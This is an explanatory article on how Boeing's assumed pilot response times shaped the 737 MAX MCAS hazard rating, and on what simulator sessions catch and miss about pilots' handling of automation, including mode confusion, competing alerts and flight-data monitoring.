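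### How an assumed response made the failure "major"

The hazard classification for MCAS depended on how quickly pilots would stop the stabilizer. Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in ordinary flight as "major", meaning it could reduce the crew's control of the aircraft or increase their workload.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) sets out the assumptions behind that rating. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, had taken part in both crash investigations. Boeing assumed that:

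- pilots would readily recognise the failure and could counter it by moving the flight controls in the normal way, without a special procedure;
- countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength;
- pilots would act immediately to reduce high control forces, for example by re-trimming;
- trained crews would follow the emergency steps they had memorised.

Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Boeing also concluded that several MCAS activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would put the stabilizer back after each.

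Because of this rating, Boeing did not consider a second sensor necessary as a backup. If it had rated the failure catastrophic, a design that depended on one sensor would have been very hard to defend, because under FAA guidance no single failure should lead to a catastrophe. The assumption about pilots therefore helped justify a design that relied on them to respond if the sensor failed.

For unusual flight conditions, such as very steep turns, Boeing rated the failure "hazardous", one step worse. The limit for a hazardous failure is one in ten million per flight hour. Boeing multiplied the system's probability of failing by one in a thousand, its figure for how often the aircraft would be in those conditions. The system could therefore fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit (1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000). The Joint Authorities Technical Review called this a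 non-standard approach, because the one in a thousand came from guidance on choosing flight tests.

### The 2012 session: four seconds and more than ten

Boeing had evidence against its assumption about pilots' reaction times before it finished the design. In November 2012, a Boeing engineer wrote to two test pilots about recent simulator assessments. The pilots had flown a wind-up turn, which grows steadily tighter, with a runaway stabilizer. One pilot recognised the failure and responded in about four seconds, with help from the person in the other seat. The second pilot, who had less help, took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. That pilot judged the result catastrophic because the crew could not stop the aircraft from going too fast.

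The engineer asked whether pilots with training and knowledge of the system would respond quickly enough for a "hazardous" rating, or whether Boeing should assume that some would not and choose "catastrophic". Boeing kept "hazardous", on the condition that pilots were trained to recognise the runaway and worked together.

The test is limited evidence about the later accidents because only two responses are on record, and the pilots were flying a manoeuvre that airline crews rarely fly. Unlike with MCAS, the stabilizer also kept moving until a pilot stopped it. But the slow response came from a test pilot in a session about this kind of failure, and a line pilot on an ordinary flight would have had less reason to expect it. One slow response out of two could have been chance, and Boeing could easily have checked by inviting more pilots to fly the same scenario.

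Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, which gave four seconds as a typical reaction time and described a response of more than ten seconds as catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA, and Boeing could not find a record of sharing the documents. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, said he had approved MCAS without knowing about the slow response, the single sensor or the repeated activations.

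The documents also linked the "hazardous" rating to training. Boeing relied on pilots' existing training for a runaway stabilizer, but it had removed the one system that could cause this kind of runaway from their manual.

### The hazard tests without the alerts

To support the hazard classification, Boeing tested the failure with pilots in an engineering simulator. Engineers moved the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose going down. After Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer in March 2016, pilots assessed the failure again in a moving simulator, and Boeing left the classification unchanged.

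Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study the response to an unwanted activation whatever its cause. The engineers therefore did not simulate the causes, such as a faulty sensor. But the angle-of-attack reading also feeds other systems, and a false one sets off other alerts. The tests left out:

- the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall;
- the alert that the two pilots' airspeed readings disagree;
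- the alert that their altitude readings disagree.

All of these occurred on both accident flights. The Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Its left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and the stick shaker started as the nose lifted for take-off. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each push with the trim switches but did not fully correct the last few.

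The Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Its left sensor read 59 degrees too high. The first MCAS movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to trim against it about three seconds after it ended. That was about 12 seconds after the failure began to move the stabilizer, three times the assumed response time. He may have been pulling back on the column before then.

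The failure also looked different from the runaway stabilizer that Boeing expected pilots to recognise. In a classic runaway, the stabilizer keeps moving towards its limit. MCAS moved it for up to ten seconds, stopped, and started again five seconds after the pilots had trimmed. The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before the crash countered several of these movements before they noticed that the automation was causing them. They used three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer, and landed safely.

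Engineers had known that a bad sensor would also trigger other systems. In June 2016, a test pilot reported that MCAS was working against his attempts to trim the aircraft, and a group met to discuss it. According to the meeting notes, the stick shaker was one of the systems that would react to a false angle of attack, and MCAS was "small in comparison". The group saw no need for a redesign. They treated the other warnings as a reason to worry less about MCAS, but did not test how those warnings would affect a crew that also had to deal with it.

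Eight days after the first crash, Boeing issued a bulletin to airlines that listed nine effects a false sensor reading could have in the cockpit, including those three alerts. The bulletin did not name MCAS. Evaluators could have produced these effects with one false sensor value in a suitable simulator, without a new theory of human behaviour.

The gap arose partly from how Boeing sorted its certification work. Boeing did not identify MCAS as a system that had to meet section 25.1302, and according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, nobody designed a human factors test for it. The FAA uses documents called "issue papers" to settle with a manufacturer how to handle a difficult feature. It wrote 88 of them on the MAX, and none was specifically about MCAS. The review also found that Boeing often used its flight-test pilots to validate key design decisions.

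The panel's members tried Boeing's engineering simulator in 2019 and found that it did not reproduce the force needed to turn the trim wheel by hand. Crews need that wheel once they have switched off the electric trim, and it gets harder to turn the faster the aircraft flies and the further it is out of trim.

The NTSB recommended in September 2019 that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume pilots will respond quickly and correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop ways to check such assumptions. An FAA office had already begun its own review of MCAS after the first crash. Its draft, which the FAA never finished, found that Boeing had met all the requirements but implied that the assumptions about reaction time were faulty, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020).

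### July 2019: the coached session

While the MAX was grounded, Boeing and the FAA tested in a simulator whether pilots could respond quickly to a faulty MCAS activation. Republican staff of the US Senate's commerce committee later investigated a July 2019 session. A whistleblower told them that Boeing officials had prompted the FAA's test pilots beforehand to "Remember, get right on that pickle switch", meaning the trim switch on the control wheel.

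One prompted pilot took about four seconds to respond, according to The Irish Times' *Boeing ‘inappropriately coached’ pilots in 737 Max test, Senate report finds*. Another took about 16 seconds, four times as long as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. Anchorage Daily News' *Boeing ‘inappropriately coached’ FAA test pilots during review of 737 Max* reports that this happened despite the prompt.

If the account is right, the pilot was told beforehand that a trim failure was coming and which control would stop it, so the four seconds measure only reaction time, not how long a pilot would take to recognize the failure. If a pilot took 16 seconds to respond, the original MCAS would have finished its full 2.5-degree movement almost seven seconds before the pilot acted.

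The Senate staff concluded that FAA and Boeing officials had decided the test's outcome in advance to confirm their assumption. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Releases Committee’s FAA Investigation Report* (2020) lists Boeing's influence on the test among the main findings. Boeing replied that it had changed as a company because of the lessons of the accidents, but it did not address the coaching.

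The FAA rejected the staff's report, saying it contained unsubstantiated allegations, according to The Irish Times. In WNYC's *Senate Report Faults FAA And Boeing For Failures In Review*, the agency defended its review of the MAX and said it was confident that the design changes had dealt with the safety problems behind the crashes.

The evidence for the coaching is weaker than the staff's conclusion suggests. It comes mainly from a whistleblower. A government lawyer stopped an FAA employee, whom the investigators took to be one of the pilots, from answering questions about the session, and the staff complained that responses to their document requests were slow and incomplete. But the FAA's general denial does not explain the 16 seconds.

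The session may also have had little effect on the final decision. According to AJOT's *Senate probe finds Boeing ‘inappropriately influenced’ Max tests*, scores of test pilots and airline crews flew simulations before the FAA approved the aircraft's return.

One whistleblower ran a separate test on a simulator of the previous 737, which had no MCAS. Three crews faced a runaway stabilizer, and the Senate Commerce Committee gives their times:

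| | Fastest crew | Middle crew | Slowest crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 7 s | 9 s | 11 s |
| Time to complete the correction | 49 s | 53 s | 62 s |

All three crews recovered. The whistleblower chose the crews and ran the test informally, so the averages deserve little weight. Still, no crew's time was close to four seconds, even though the crews faced a plain runaway without the extra alerts a failed sensor causes. At the MCAS rate, the stabilizer would have moved 1.9 degrees before the fastest crew identified the problem. The two sets of times also show that a single "response time" can mislead, since a crew may start responding after ten seconds but need most of a minute to finish.

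### December 2019: airline crews and unfinished checklists

In December 2019, crews from American Airlines, United Airlines, Southwest Airlines and Aeromexico flew simulated emergencies with Boeing's redesigned software. The scenarios included failures similar to those in the two crashes. The crews had taken the additional training Boeing was proposing for MAX pilots.

None of the crews lost the aircraft, but they made extensive errors, according to an FAA letter to Boeing described in *FAA tells Boeing more training for 737 Max pilots may be needed* (Levin, 2020). They did not finish the emergency checklists related to MCAS, and they had difficulty with the procedures for failed sensors, false altitude and airspeed readings, and the autopilot. Some were confused about how the autopilot behaved, and the aircraft's warnings distracted them.

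The earlier hazard tests had left out these conditions. Crews had to cope with several symptoms of one fault, and to choose and complete the right procedures while the warnings continued. Boeing's new software could stop MCAS from repeatedly pushing the nose down, but it could not by itself make a failed sensor easy to diagnose.

After reviewing the steps the crews had missed, the FAA told Boeing in February 2020 that more tests were necessary and that pilots might need further training. The crews had already taken Boeing's revised course, so their errors could reflect problems with the training, the checklists, the alerts or a combination of these. The published accounts don't separate these causes, and they don't include response times or the number of crews.

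Boeing changed its position before the letter arrived. It had sold the MAX as so similar to earlier 737s that their pilots needed only a short course on a tablet, and avoiding simulator training had been a key goal of the programme. On 7 January 2020, it recommended that all pilots moving to the MAX train in a simulator first. The December sessions, which used pilots who had no part in designing the system, led to this change after years of internal assessments had not.

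### September 2020: the multinational evaluation

The FAA also asked the Joint Operations Evaluation Board, a group of pilot-training experts from the United States, Europe, Canada and Brazil, to carry out similar reviews. In September 2020 the four authorities met at Gatwick, near London, for about nine days. Airline crews with different levels of experience took the training Boeing now proposed and then flew the simulator.

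In this evaluation, the regulators mainly wanted to know whether the new course prepared ordinary crews to handle the aircraft, and the FAA used the results in its training requirements for the MAX. The evaluation did not produce a new general figure for recognition or reaction time, and could hardly have done so, because the crews had just practised the relevant failures.

The involvement of four regulators in the July 2019 session reduced the risk that the test would be steered toward confirming an old assumption. A manufacturer and one agency may share an interest in that result, but the three foreign authorities would decide for themselves whether to accept the aircraft.

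### Could the Ethiopian crew have recovered?

Boeing's assumption can still be defended on the grounds that the aircraft was recoverable. When Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022, US accident investigators agreed that MCAS had helped to cause the crash, but argued that the crew could have saved the aircraft by following existing procedures. In their view, the pilots had not used the electric trim adequately or managed the engines' thrust properly.

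Parts of the accident record support this view. On the Lion Air plane's previous flight, the crew recovered from the same fault without knowing that MCAS existed. After the Lion Air crash, four months before the Ethiopian flight, the FAA ordered airlines to add a description of the failure to the flight manual.

The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches, the central step of the runaway stabilizer procedure, but the stabilizer was still well out of position and they had to keep pulling on the column. Flight recorder data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before impact. The pilots trimmed briefly, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. A crew that had first returned the stabilizer to its proper position with the electric trim, and kept its speed down, would have had a much easier task.

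The fact that a crew could have recovered doesn't show that the classification was right, because the classification depended on how many crews would recover. On the three flights the NTSB examined, the pilots responded in three different ways and one crew landed. Three flights are too few to give a reliable rate, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that trained pilots would readily recognise the failure and immediately correct it.

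The Joint Authorities Technical Review also objected that Boeing made the pilots' response the main protection against MCAS hazards. Boeing's own instructions called for engineers to remove a hazard or protect against it in the design before relying on pilots.

### What changed in the aircraft and in training

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. Boeing had changed MCAS in three main ways:

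- MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches itself off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It activates once when the angle of attack becomes too high, and does not start again unless the angle first returns to normal.
- It can no longer move the stabilizer so far that pilots are unable to hold the nose up with the control column alone.

The changes made the four-second reaction time less important. With the original software, a bad sensor could start a series of movements that the crew had to stop, whereas with the new software it should disable MCAS before MCAS does anything. If MCAS does activate wrongly, a pilot who takes 10 or 16 seconds to find the trim switch should still be able to control the aircraft by pulling back on the control column.

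Boeing also corrected a software fault that had disabled a separate alert on most MAX aircraft. The alert tells pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. Boeing had known of the fault since 2017 and had planned to fix it in 2020. The FAA also required revised checklists, including those for a runaway stabilizer and unreliable airspeed.

Pilots now have to train in a full flight simulator before they fly the MAX. They see MCAS activate, deal with a runaway stabilizer, turn the trim wheel by hand and fly with a failed angle-of-attack sensor and the alerts it causes. In December 2022, Congress required Boeing to give the MAX an additional, calculated source of angle-of-attack data and a way for the crew to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings.

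## Which automation problems simulator sessions find and miss

Boeing's hazard tests missed the 737 MAX's competing alerts because the scenario did not include them. Since the early 1990s, researchers have shown that even an hour in a simulator can reveal a good deal about how pilots misunderstand automation, if the flight gives them a chance to make mistakes. Problems that develop over years of airline flying are much harder to reproduce in a session.

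### Mode confusion

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) describe an experiment with 20 airline pilots and the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300. After surveying pilots and watching training courses to learn which parts of the system caused trouble, they designed a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco that would require pilots to use each of these parts. Each pilot flew it separately in a training simulator without motion. An instructor sat in the other seat and also acted as the air traffic controller, while an observer introduced failures and noted what the pilot did. In quiet moments, the pilots answered questions about what the automation would do next.

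Fourteen of the pilots had flown the 737-300 for an airline, and six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. The group did much worse in situations that rarely come up in airline flying.

| What the pilots had to do or know | Pilots (out of 20) who got it right |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle when abandoning a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
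| Predict the two main mode labels during the take-off roll | 5 |
| Give the height below which go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways to leave approach mode once it is guiding the aircraft down to the runway | 3 |
| Explain how the system holds its speed in a "path" descent | 9 |
| Explain how the system holds its speed in a "speed" descent | 8 |

On take-off, the 737-300's autothrottle keeps driving the engines towards take-off thrust until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. If a pilot pulls the thrust levers back before then without disconnecting the autothrottle, the levers move forward again. Three more pilots remembered this when the experimenters asked them directly, and two others said they would hold the levers back by hand. The pilots only described what they would do, so the experiment can't show how many would have felt the levers move and recovered.

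Seven pilots did not know any way to disengage the automation in approach mode. They would have had to experiment if a controller had told them to turn immediately to avoid another aircraft. While flying, eight pilots selected approach mode without first lowering the target altitude and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

Airline experience helped with everyday habits. Five of the six new pilots forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering a new target, nine times in all. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots did so, once each. But the two groups differed greatly on only three tasks, and the experienced pilots also had trouble with the rare tasks. Some pilots could recite a fact about the system but not use it in flight, so a written test would have overstated their ability.

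*Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) reports a later study in a full simulation of the more highly automated Airbus A320. Pilots still made mode errors, and the automation still surprised them. There also seemed to be more times when a pilot could step in too late, or not at all, after the automation did something unwanted. Sarter and Woods suggested that this was because the A320's automation did more without the pilot and its parts were more closely connected.

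### Mode changes that nobody notices

A mode can change without pilot action, for example when the aircraft levels off at a target altitude. Researchers can use eye tracking to check whether pilots look at the flight mode annunciator when this happens.

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tested ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Mumaw (2000) described the study in *What's it doing now?*, a talk he gave while working at Boeing. The pilots flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles, using real airline checklists and procedures, and the person in the other seat worked with the experimenters. At three points in the flight, the experimenters replaced a mode label with one that made no sense in that situation, without changing the aircraft's behaviour.

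*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a review for the FAA, reports that the pilots looked at the mode display 2.5% of the time. Their average glance lasted 0.4 seconds, so they looked roughly once every 16 seconds. Between 10 and 12 pilots looked at each of the three wrong labels. One pilot noticed that something was wrong with one label, and nobody noticed anything wrong with the other two.

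The pilots had some excuse, because they were watching speed, altitude and attitude closely and the aircraft was still doing what they wanted. But a mode change may not affect the flight until much later. In the same flight, the pilots had to enter a new cruising altitude, which switched the automation to a mode in which the aircraft would not start its descent at the planned point unless they took an extra step. Their speed and altitude would look normal until that point.

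Pilots looked at the mode display more in other studies that Sarter reviewed. In an Airbus A340 simulator, the pilots flying looked at it 4.7% of the time. In a NASA simulator, where crews flew only approaches, at least one of the two pilots was looking at it about 12% of the time. Pilots may have more reason to check their modes during an approach. Looking more often would probably help pilots catch mode changes they would otherwise miss, but it would not have helped the 747 pilots who looked straight at a wrong label.

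A second pilot may not notice what the first one misses. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of Boeing 737 crews. With the autopilot on, both pilots looked less at the attitude display and more at the navigation display. Two pilots who shift their attention in the same way are likely to miss the same things. A session that tracks only one pilot, or puts a confederate in the other seat, cannot show whether a real crew shares this pattern.

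PsyPost's *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* describes a computer model that used eye movements to identify, with 97% accuracy, which member of a two-person crew was flying. Engineers might eventually use such a model to spot an overloaded pilot during a session. But the model relied mainly on how long and how often each pilot looked at a tracking task, which doesn't show whether either pilot understood what the automation was doing.

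Pilots can also miss something that disappears. In the 737-300 experiment, the observer waited until about 3,000 feet and switched off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope pointer and the flight director's steering bars vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display. In Newton and colleagues' headset experiment, some of the captains who landed without a flight director may have noticed the failure and decided to continue. Engineers therefore need to record when a pilot notices a failure as well as what the pilot does next.

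### Alerts that compete

Engineers can expose competing alerts by simulating the original fault, such as a bad sensor, and letting every system that depends on it respond. They can then see which alert the crew deals with first and whether somebody keeps flying the aircraft.

*Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning as Expected* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), an FAA-sponsored review from the Volpe Center, describes how hard it can be for a crew to respond to a failure in service. In October 2008, false sensor data and a software fault made a Qantas Airbus A330 dive suddenly, twice, during cruise, seriously injuring twelve people. Many of the alerts the crew received were false. Each new caution went to the top of the message list, and some kept coming back, so the crew could not work through them. The captain never diagnosed the fault,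 but he saw that the first officer's displays were working correctly and used those and the standby instruments to land.

Sarter describes a simulator experiment in which the airspeeds shown to the two pilots of an A320 slowly drifted apart. Among the six crews, pilots who spent more time checking each other's display found the fault sooner. In the two MAX accidents, according to Chandra and colleagues, neither pilot seems to have noticed that the displays disagreed.

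Crews are sometimes right to ignore an alert. In November 2010, an engine failed on a Qantas Airbus A380 and damaged many other systems. The crew spent 50 minutes working through alert messages while new ones kept appearing. They decided together to ignore an instruction to transfer fuel, which was right because a tank was damaged. An observer who only checked whether the crew completed each instruction would have marked this as an error.

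Both Qantas flights had more than two pilots on board, and the A380 had five. A certification session with two pilots has fewer people to share the work, so a scenario with that many messages would be harder for them than it was for the Qantas crews.

### Checklists that do not fit

On 15 January 2009, a US Airways A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting birds about 2,800 feet above New York. The crew used the closest matching checklist, for a failure of both engines. It was written for failures at much higher altitudes, and they did not have time to finish it. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator, from memory, earlier than the checklist called for. The aircraft landed in the Hudson River less than four minutes after the bird strike, and everyone survived.

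A crew trying the checklist at low altitude in a simulator could have found that weakness. Engineers can test other checklists the same way, by introducing the failure with too little time left to finish the checklist or by combining two failures that have separate checklists. They can then see where the crew gives up.

Such tests need not be expensive. In a 2005 study by Au, which Chandra and colleagues summarise, 16 Boeing 737 pilots sat in front of a poster of the flight deck while an experimenter described the signs of a failure. The study covered five failures, including a runaway stabilizer. Au told the pilots the study was about designing new alerts so they would not review their emergency procedures beforehand. The pilots had trouble identifying the failures and choosing the right checklist. They also skipped steps, added steps or did them in the wrong order.

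Which problems a session reveals also depends on what evaluators measure. In a 1997 study by Hamman, crews either recalled the first steps of an emergency procedure from memory or read them from a short checklist. Checklist crews made fewer errors and received better ratings but took longer, so an evaluation that scored only speed would have favoured memory.

### Failures that nobody scripted

A working group of the FAA and the aviation industry reported in 2013 that manufacturers find it increasingly difficult to test every combination of failures, because modern systems are closely integrated. An aircraft with 100 parts that could each fail would have 4,950 pairs of failures and 161,700 sets of three. Boeing's programme for the 777-9 had about 70 scenarios.

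Most of those combinations are too unlikely or too harmless to need testing. Engineers can concentrate on failures with a common cause, such as systems that use the same sensor, but only for connections they know about. If Airbus had known before 2008 that false data could make the A330 dive, it would presumably have corrected the software rather than written a scenario about it.

A scenario can be useful without predicting the exact failure. For example, a session can test whether a crew can work out which instruments to trust, a skill that would help with many faults. But it gives little evidence of how a crew would handle a fault whose symptoms nobody imagined.

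### Years of reliable automation

The FAA has estimated that airlines use automation for 90% of flight time, which leaves pilots little practice at flying by hand. The 2013 working group warned that pilots' manual skills could decline and that they could rely too much on automation. Simulator sessions test pilots with their current skills, so they cannot show how well crews will fly the same aircraft in 20 years, after a career of using its autopilot.

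A 1998 industry study, also summarised by Chandra and colleagues, found that engines had become much more reliable over about 20 years, but accidents in which a crew mishandled an engine problem were as common per departure as before. Because engine problems had become rarer, crews must have mishandled a larger share of them. One possible reason was that new pilots no longer started out as flight engineers, the third crew members who used to monitor the engines. Simulator tests of an individual aircraft would not have predicted this trend.

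Mumaw described why years of airline flying don't necessarily improve pilots' understanding of automation. Courses for a new type taught only the basics and expected pilots to learn the rest on the job, where they had no teacher and got little feedback from the system. That fits the 737-300 experiment, in which experienced pilots knew the everyday tasks but had gaps in their knowledge of rare events.

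Reliable automation may also change what pilots think about. In *Thoughts in Flight*, 18 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator and reported their thoughts when asked. With more automation, fewer of their thoughts were about the task at hand. This is not necessarily bad, because one benefit of automation is that it lets pilots think ahead. But a pilot's mind may wander further after ten years of watching an autopilot work correctly than it does while answering a researcher's questions in a simulator.

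### Tired crews, airline habits and an audience

An hour-long simulator flight can't show how pilots would handle the last hour of a long working day. Chandra and colleagues describe a Boeing 737 crew whose flight director worked only intermittently. The autothrottle then disconnected, and warning lights came on that did not match the aircraft's behaviour. The crew's handbook did not cover the problem. They considered the darkness, the mountains and their long duty day when deciding to turn back. Engineers could reproduce the failures easily in a simulator and the darkness fairly well. They would have to keep the crew working all day beforehand to reproduce the fatigue, which would add to the cost of testing each crew.

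Airline practice is also difficult to represent in a simulator session because procedures differ between airlines. Researchers found that the number of emergency steps pilots were expected to memorise ranged from 1 to 87 across 11 operators. One airline had 10 for a runaway stabilizer on the Boeing 737 alone, although the FAA advises no more than three per checklist. A manufacturer that tests only its own short checklist won't learn how crews cope with one that an airline has lengthened. The 747-400 experiment partly avoided this problem by using airline procedures, but it covered only two airlines.

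The definition of an error may depend on the airline. Roelen and Wever studied 476 accidents from 1990 to 2000 and found inappropriate responses to failures in 25% of cases on older aircraft and 4% on the latest ones. They counted a response as wrong if it broke the manufacturer's procedure, even when the pilots had followed their airline's manual.

Pilots also pay more attention when they expect trouble. In another experiment that Sarter describes, 12 A320 pilots paused in the middle of a flight and learned that a fault would occur when they resumed. Before the pause, they had looked mostly at the navigation and main flight displays, but afterwards they concentrated on the screen that shows system faults. Crews in a certification session similarly expect trouble, and they also know that people are watching.

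These conditions mostly make crews look better than they would be in service, so an error in a session deserves more weight than a clean result. Inexperience can make crews look worse. The pilots new to the 737-300 often forgot to switch on a mode, but the experienced pilots' results suggest that most of the new pilots would soon have learned to do it.

### What in-service monitoring adds

Once an aircraft is in service, airlines and regulators can collect evidence from flights with tired crews, pilots whose skills have faded and each airline's own procedures. This evidence can reveal some of the problems that simulator sessions miss, but only after the aircraft is carrying passengers, and some mistakes leave no record.

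Pilots' own reports are the best source for what a crew was thinking. In the United States, pilots can file these reports with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Chandra and colleagues examined 20 reports of malfunctions that threatened, or could have threatened, control of the aircraft. Crews had difficulty diagnosing the problem in about half, and in nearly all they could not fix it in flight. Most of the checklists worked, but in two events the handbook could not resolve several failures at once. Crews also found it hard to decide when to stop troubleshooting and divert. A simulator session that ends with the correct diagnosis would not test that decision.

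Burian and Barshi's *A Review of ASRS Reports* covers 107 reports of emergencies and abnormal events. Crews generally did well in situations they had trained for, but often felt unprepared for what actually happened. They handled 25 of the 107 cases well. Reporting is voluntary, so this is not a success rate for all flights.

Reports also depend on memory, usually come from one person and rarely include how long anything took. Above all, pilots can report only what they notice, so the 747-400 pilots who looked at a wrong mode label without noticing the error would not have reported it.

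Observers riding in the cockpit on ordinary flights can catch some of these mistakes. They found that malfunctions threatened flight path management on 20% of flights. Their observations measure how often problems occur much better than voluntary reports do, although these crews also know they are being watched.

Flight recorders avoid that problem and cover far more flights. McCollum's *First-Time Measures of Pilot Performance Have Potential to Transform Aviation Safety* describes a project at MITRE, which runs a research centre for the FAA. The researchers searched five years of data from 30 million flights for stalls and for aircraft that came too close together. They found about 16,000 relevant records, or about one per 1,900 flights. They used the recorded alerts and control inputs to measure how long crews took over each recovery step and whether they did the steps in the right order.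 They then estimated the probability that a crew would make a mistake or run out of time.

No simulator programme could produce anywhere near 16,000 unplanned events. Manufacturers could use such figures in place of assumed response times, although MITRE still wanted the FAA, airlines and manufacturers to check its models. But both kinds of event have a recognisable start and a set recovery procedure, and mode confusion often has neither. A recorder also doesn't show where the pilots looked or what they expected, and there is no flight data on a new display until airlines are using it.

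Even after an accident, the records can be incomplete. The flight recorder on the Ethiopian Airlines flight did not store two of the alerts, for disagreeing altitudes and airspeeds. The Qantas A380 flew for so long after its engine failed that the cockpit voice recorder no longer held the beginning of the emergency, so investigators had to rely on the crew's memory for the first messages.

Information also has to reach someone who can act on it. The FAA's 1996 team found that organisations did not share enough of what they learned in service, and urged the industry to collect data on incidents and errors before they led to accidents. On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before it crashed, the crew recovered from the same fault. Investigators classified that flight as a serious incident that required its own investigation, but only after the crash.

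## How pilots' feedback changes a design

Boeing has more than 10,000 notes from observers in the last phase of the 777-9 evaluation. Each describes what a crew did at a particular moment. Before engineers can act on a note, they need to know whether other crews had the same trouble, what harm it could do and what caused it. Then they decide whether to change the aircraft or ask pilots to adapt to it.

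### From an observer's note to a decision

Take an invented example. On a new airliner, a pilot who wants a different arrival runway selects it on a touchscreen and then presses "enter". Until the pilot does so, the flight management system keeps the old runway. Five crews fly a scenario in which a controller changes the runway late, and observers write three notes:

- Crew 2: "Pilot flying selects new runway, answers radio, does not press enter."
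- Crew 4: "Pilot monitoring asks why we are turning left."
- Crew 5: "Crew selects the runway a second time."

If engineers sort the notes by type of error, these three may end up in different categories. If they sort by task, all three fall under "changing a runway", and engineers can then see in the simulator's log that the crew in each case had left the new runway unentered. They may also find that crew 1 made the same mistake and corrected it before anyone wrote it down. Engineers should therefore count crews rather than notes, since several observers may record one dramatic mistake while nobody records a less obvious one.

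Next, they judge how serious the error is. The aircraft would keep flying towards the old runway, which could bring it close to other traffic or high ground. The second pilot, the controller or an alert might catch the error first. When three crews in five make the same mistake, it can be treated as more than a fluke. If only one crew had made it, the possible harm should matter more than the number of crews.

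To find the cause, the engineers replay the video and question the pilots. Suppose all three crews knew they had to press "enter", but a radio call interrupted them. The screen showed the new runway in the same colour whether or not they had pressed it, so nothing reminded them to. More training is unlikely to help people who already knew the step. The FAA's *Controls for Flightdeck Systems*, draft guidance from August 2026, recommends that manufacturers include interruptions when they evaluate controls, and make it clear to pilots that composing an entry and submitting it are separate steps.

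### Design, alert, procedure or training

The engineers now have four possible remedies, which they can also combine.

| Remedy | In the runway example | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Show the runway in another colour until the pilot enters it | New software and new tests | The new display may cause a different error |
| Alert | Sound a tone if the entry stays unfinished | New software and tests alongside the other alerts | The tone may be a nuisance or compete with something urgent |
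| Procedure | The pilot monitoring reads out the active runway after each change | New manuals and checklists | A busy crew may skip the step, or an airline may alter it |
| Training | Instructors interrupt pilots while they change a runway | Course time for every pilot | Pilots forget, especially when tired |

Late in a programme, extra training is usually the manufacturer's cheapest remedy for a design problem. To change a display after the software is final, the manufacturer has to write and check new code, test the display again and perhaps repeat work that the regulator had already accepted. Adding 20 minutes to a course requires none of that and may not delay the first delivery. But airlines bear much of the cost. A 20-minute lesson for 10,000 pilots takes more than 3,300 hours of pilots' time, and airlines have to keep teaching it for as long as the aircraft flies.

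A design change is more robust than training because it works on every flight, including one with a tired crew that took the course two years ago. Engineers still have to test the change with new crews, because the original ones know about the problem. If 60% of crews would still forget to press "enter", the chance of five new crews all remembering would be only 1%, but a rarer mistake could easily go unnoticed in such a small test.

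When a manufacturer chooses training, someone has to check that the training works. In ACT ARC's *Flight Standardization Board Assessment of Pilot Intervention Requirements* (2021), the committee pointed out that the FAA did not require its training board to evaluate the pilot responses that manufacturers rely on in their safety analyses, or the training for them. Members agreed that the FAA should review this but disagreed on how. Airbus, Boeing and other manufacturers wanted industry working groups to help develop the guidance. The pilots' union, two airline associations and the training company CAE wanted the board itself to evaluate the training whenever a manufacturer used an expected pilot response to lower the severity of a new kind of failure. Evaluation by the board would be the better safeguard against using training as a convenient late fix, because the manufacturer would have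 to show that crews could do what it had assumed.

Early sessions keep all four remedies affordable because, as Glende (1997) explains in *The Boeing 777*, a change costs more the later a manufacturer makes it. Glende, the 777's chief systems engineer, reports 60% to 90% fewer changes and fitting problems than on the earlier 767, after Boeing brought designers, factory staff and airlines together from the start. That reduction came largely from parts that fitted together, so it doesn't measure the value of early pilot sessions. But late changes to a display also cost more, so once the software is final, the manufacturer is more likely to put a warning in the manual than to change the colour of a runway label.

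### The Airbus procedure

When Cathay Pacific crews flew the A350-1000 simulators in 2017, Airbus learned that the airline handled reported faults differently than Airbus had expected. Airbus's procedure started from the aircraft's automatic log of system failures and from the minimum equipment list, which sets out what may be out of order when an aircraft departs. But airline maintenance staff have little time between flights, so they first ran a separate procedure to confirm that the fault was real. If the fault was not real, the aircraft could leave without further investigation.

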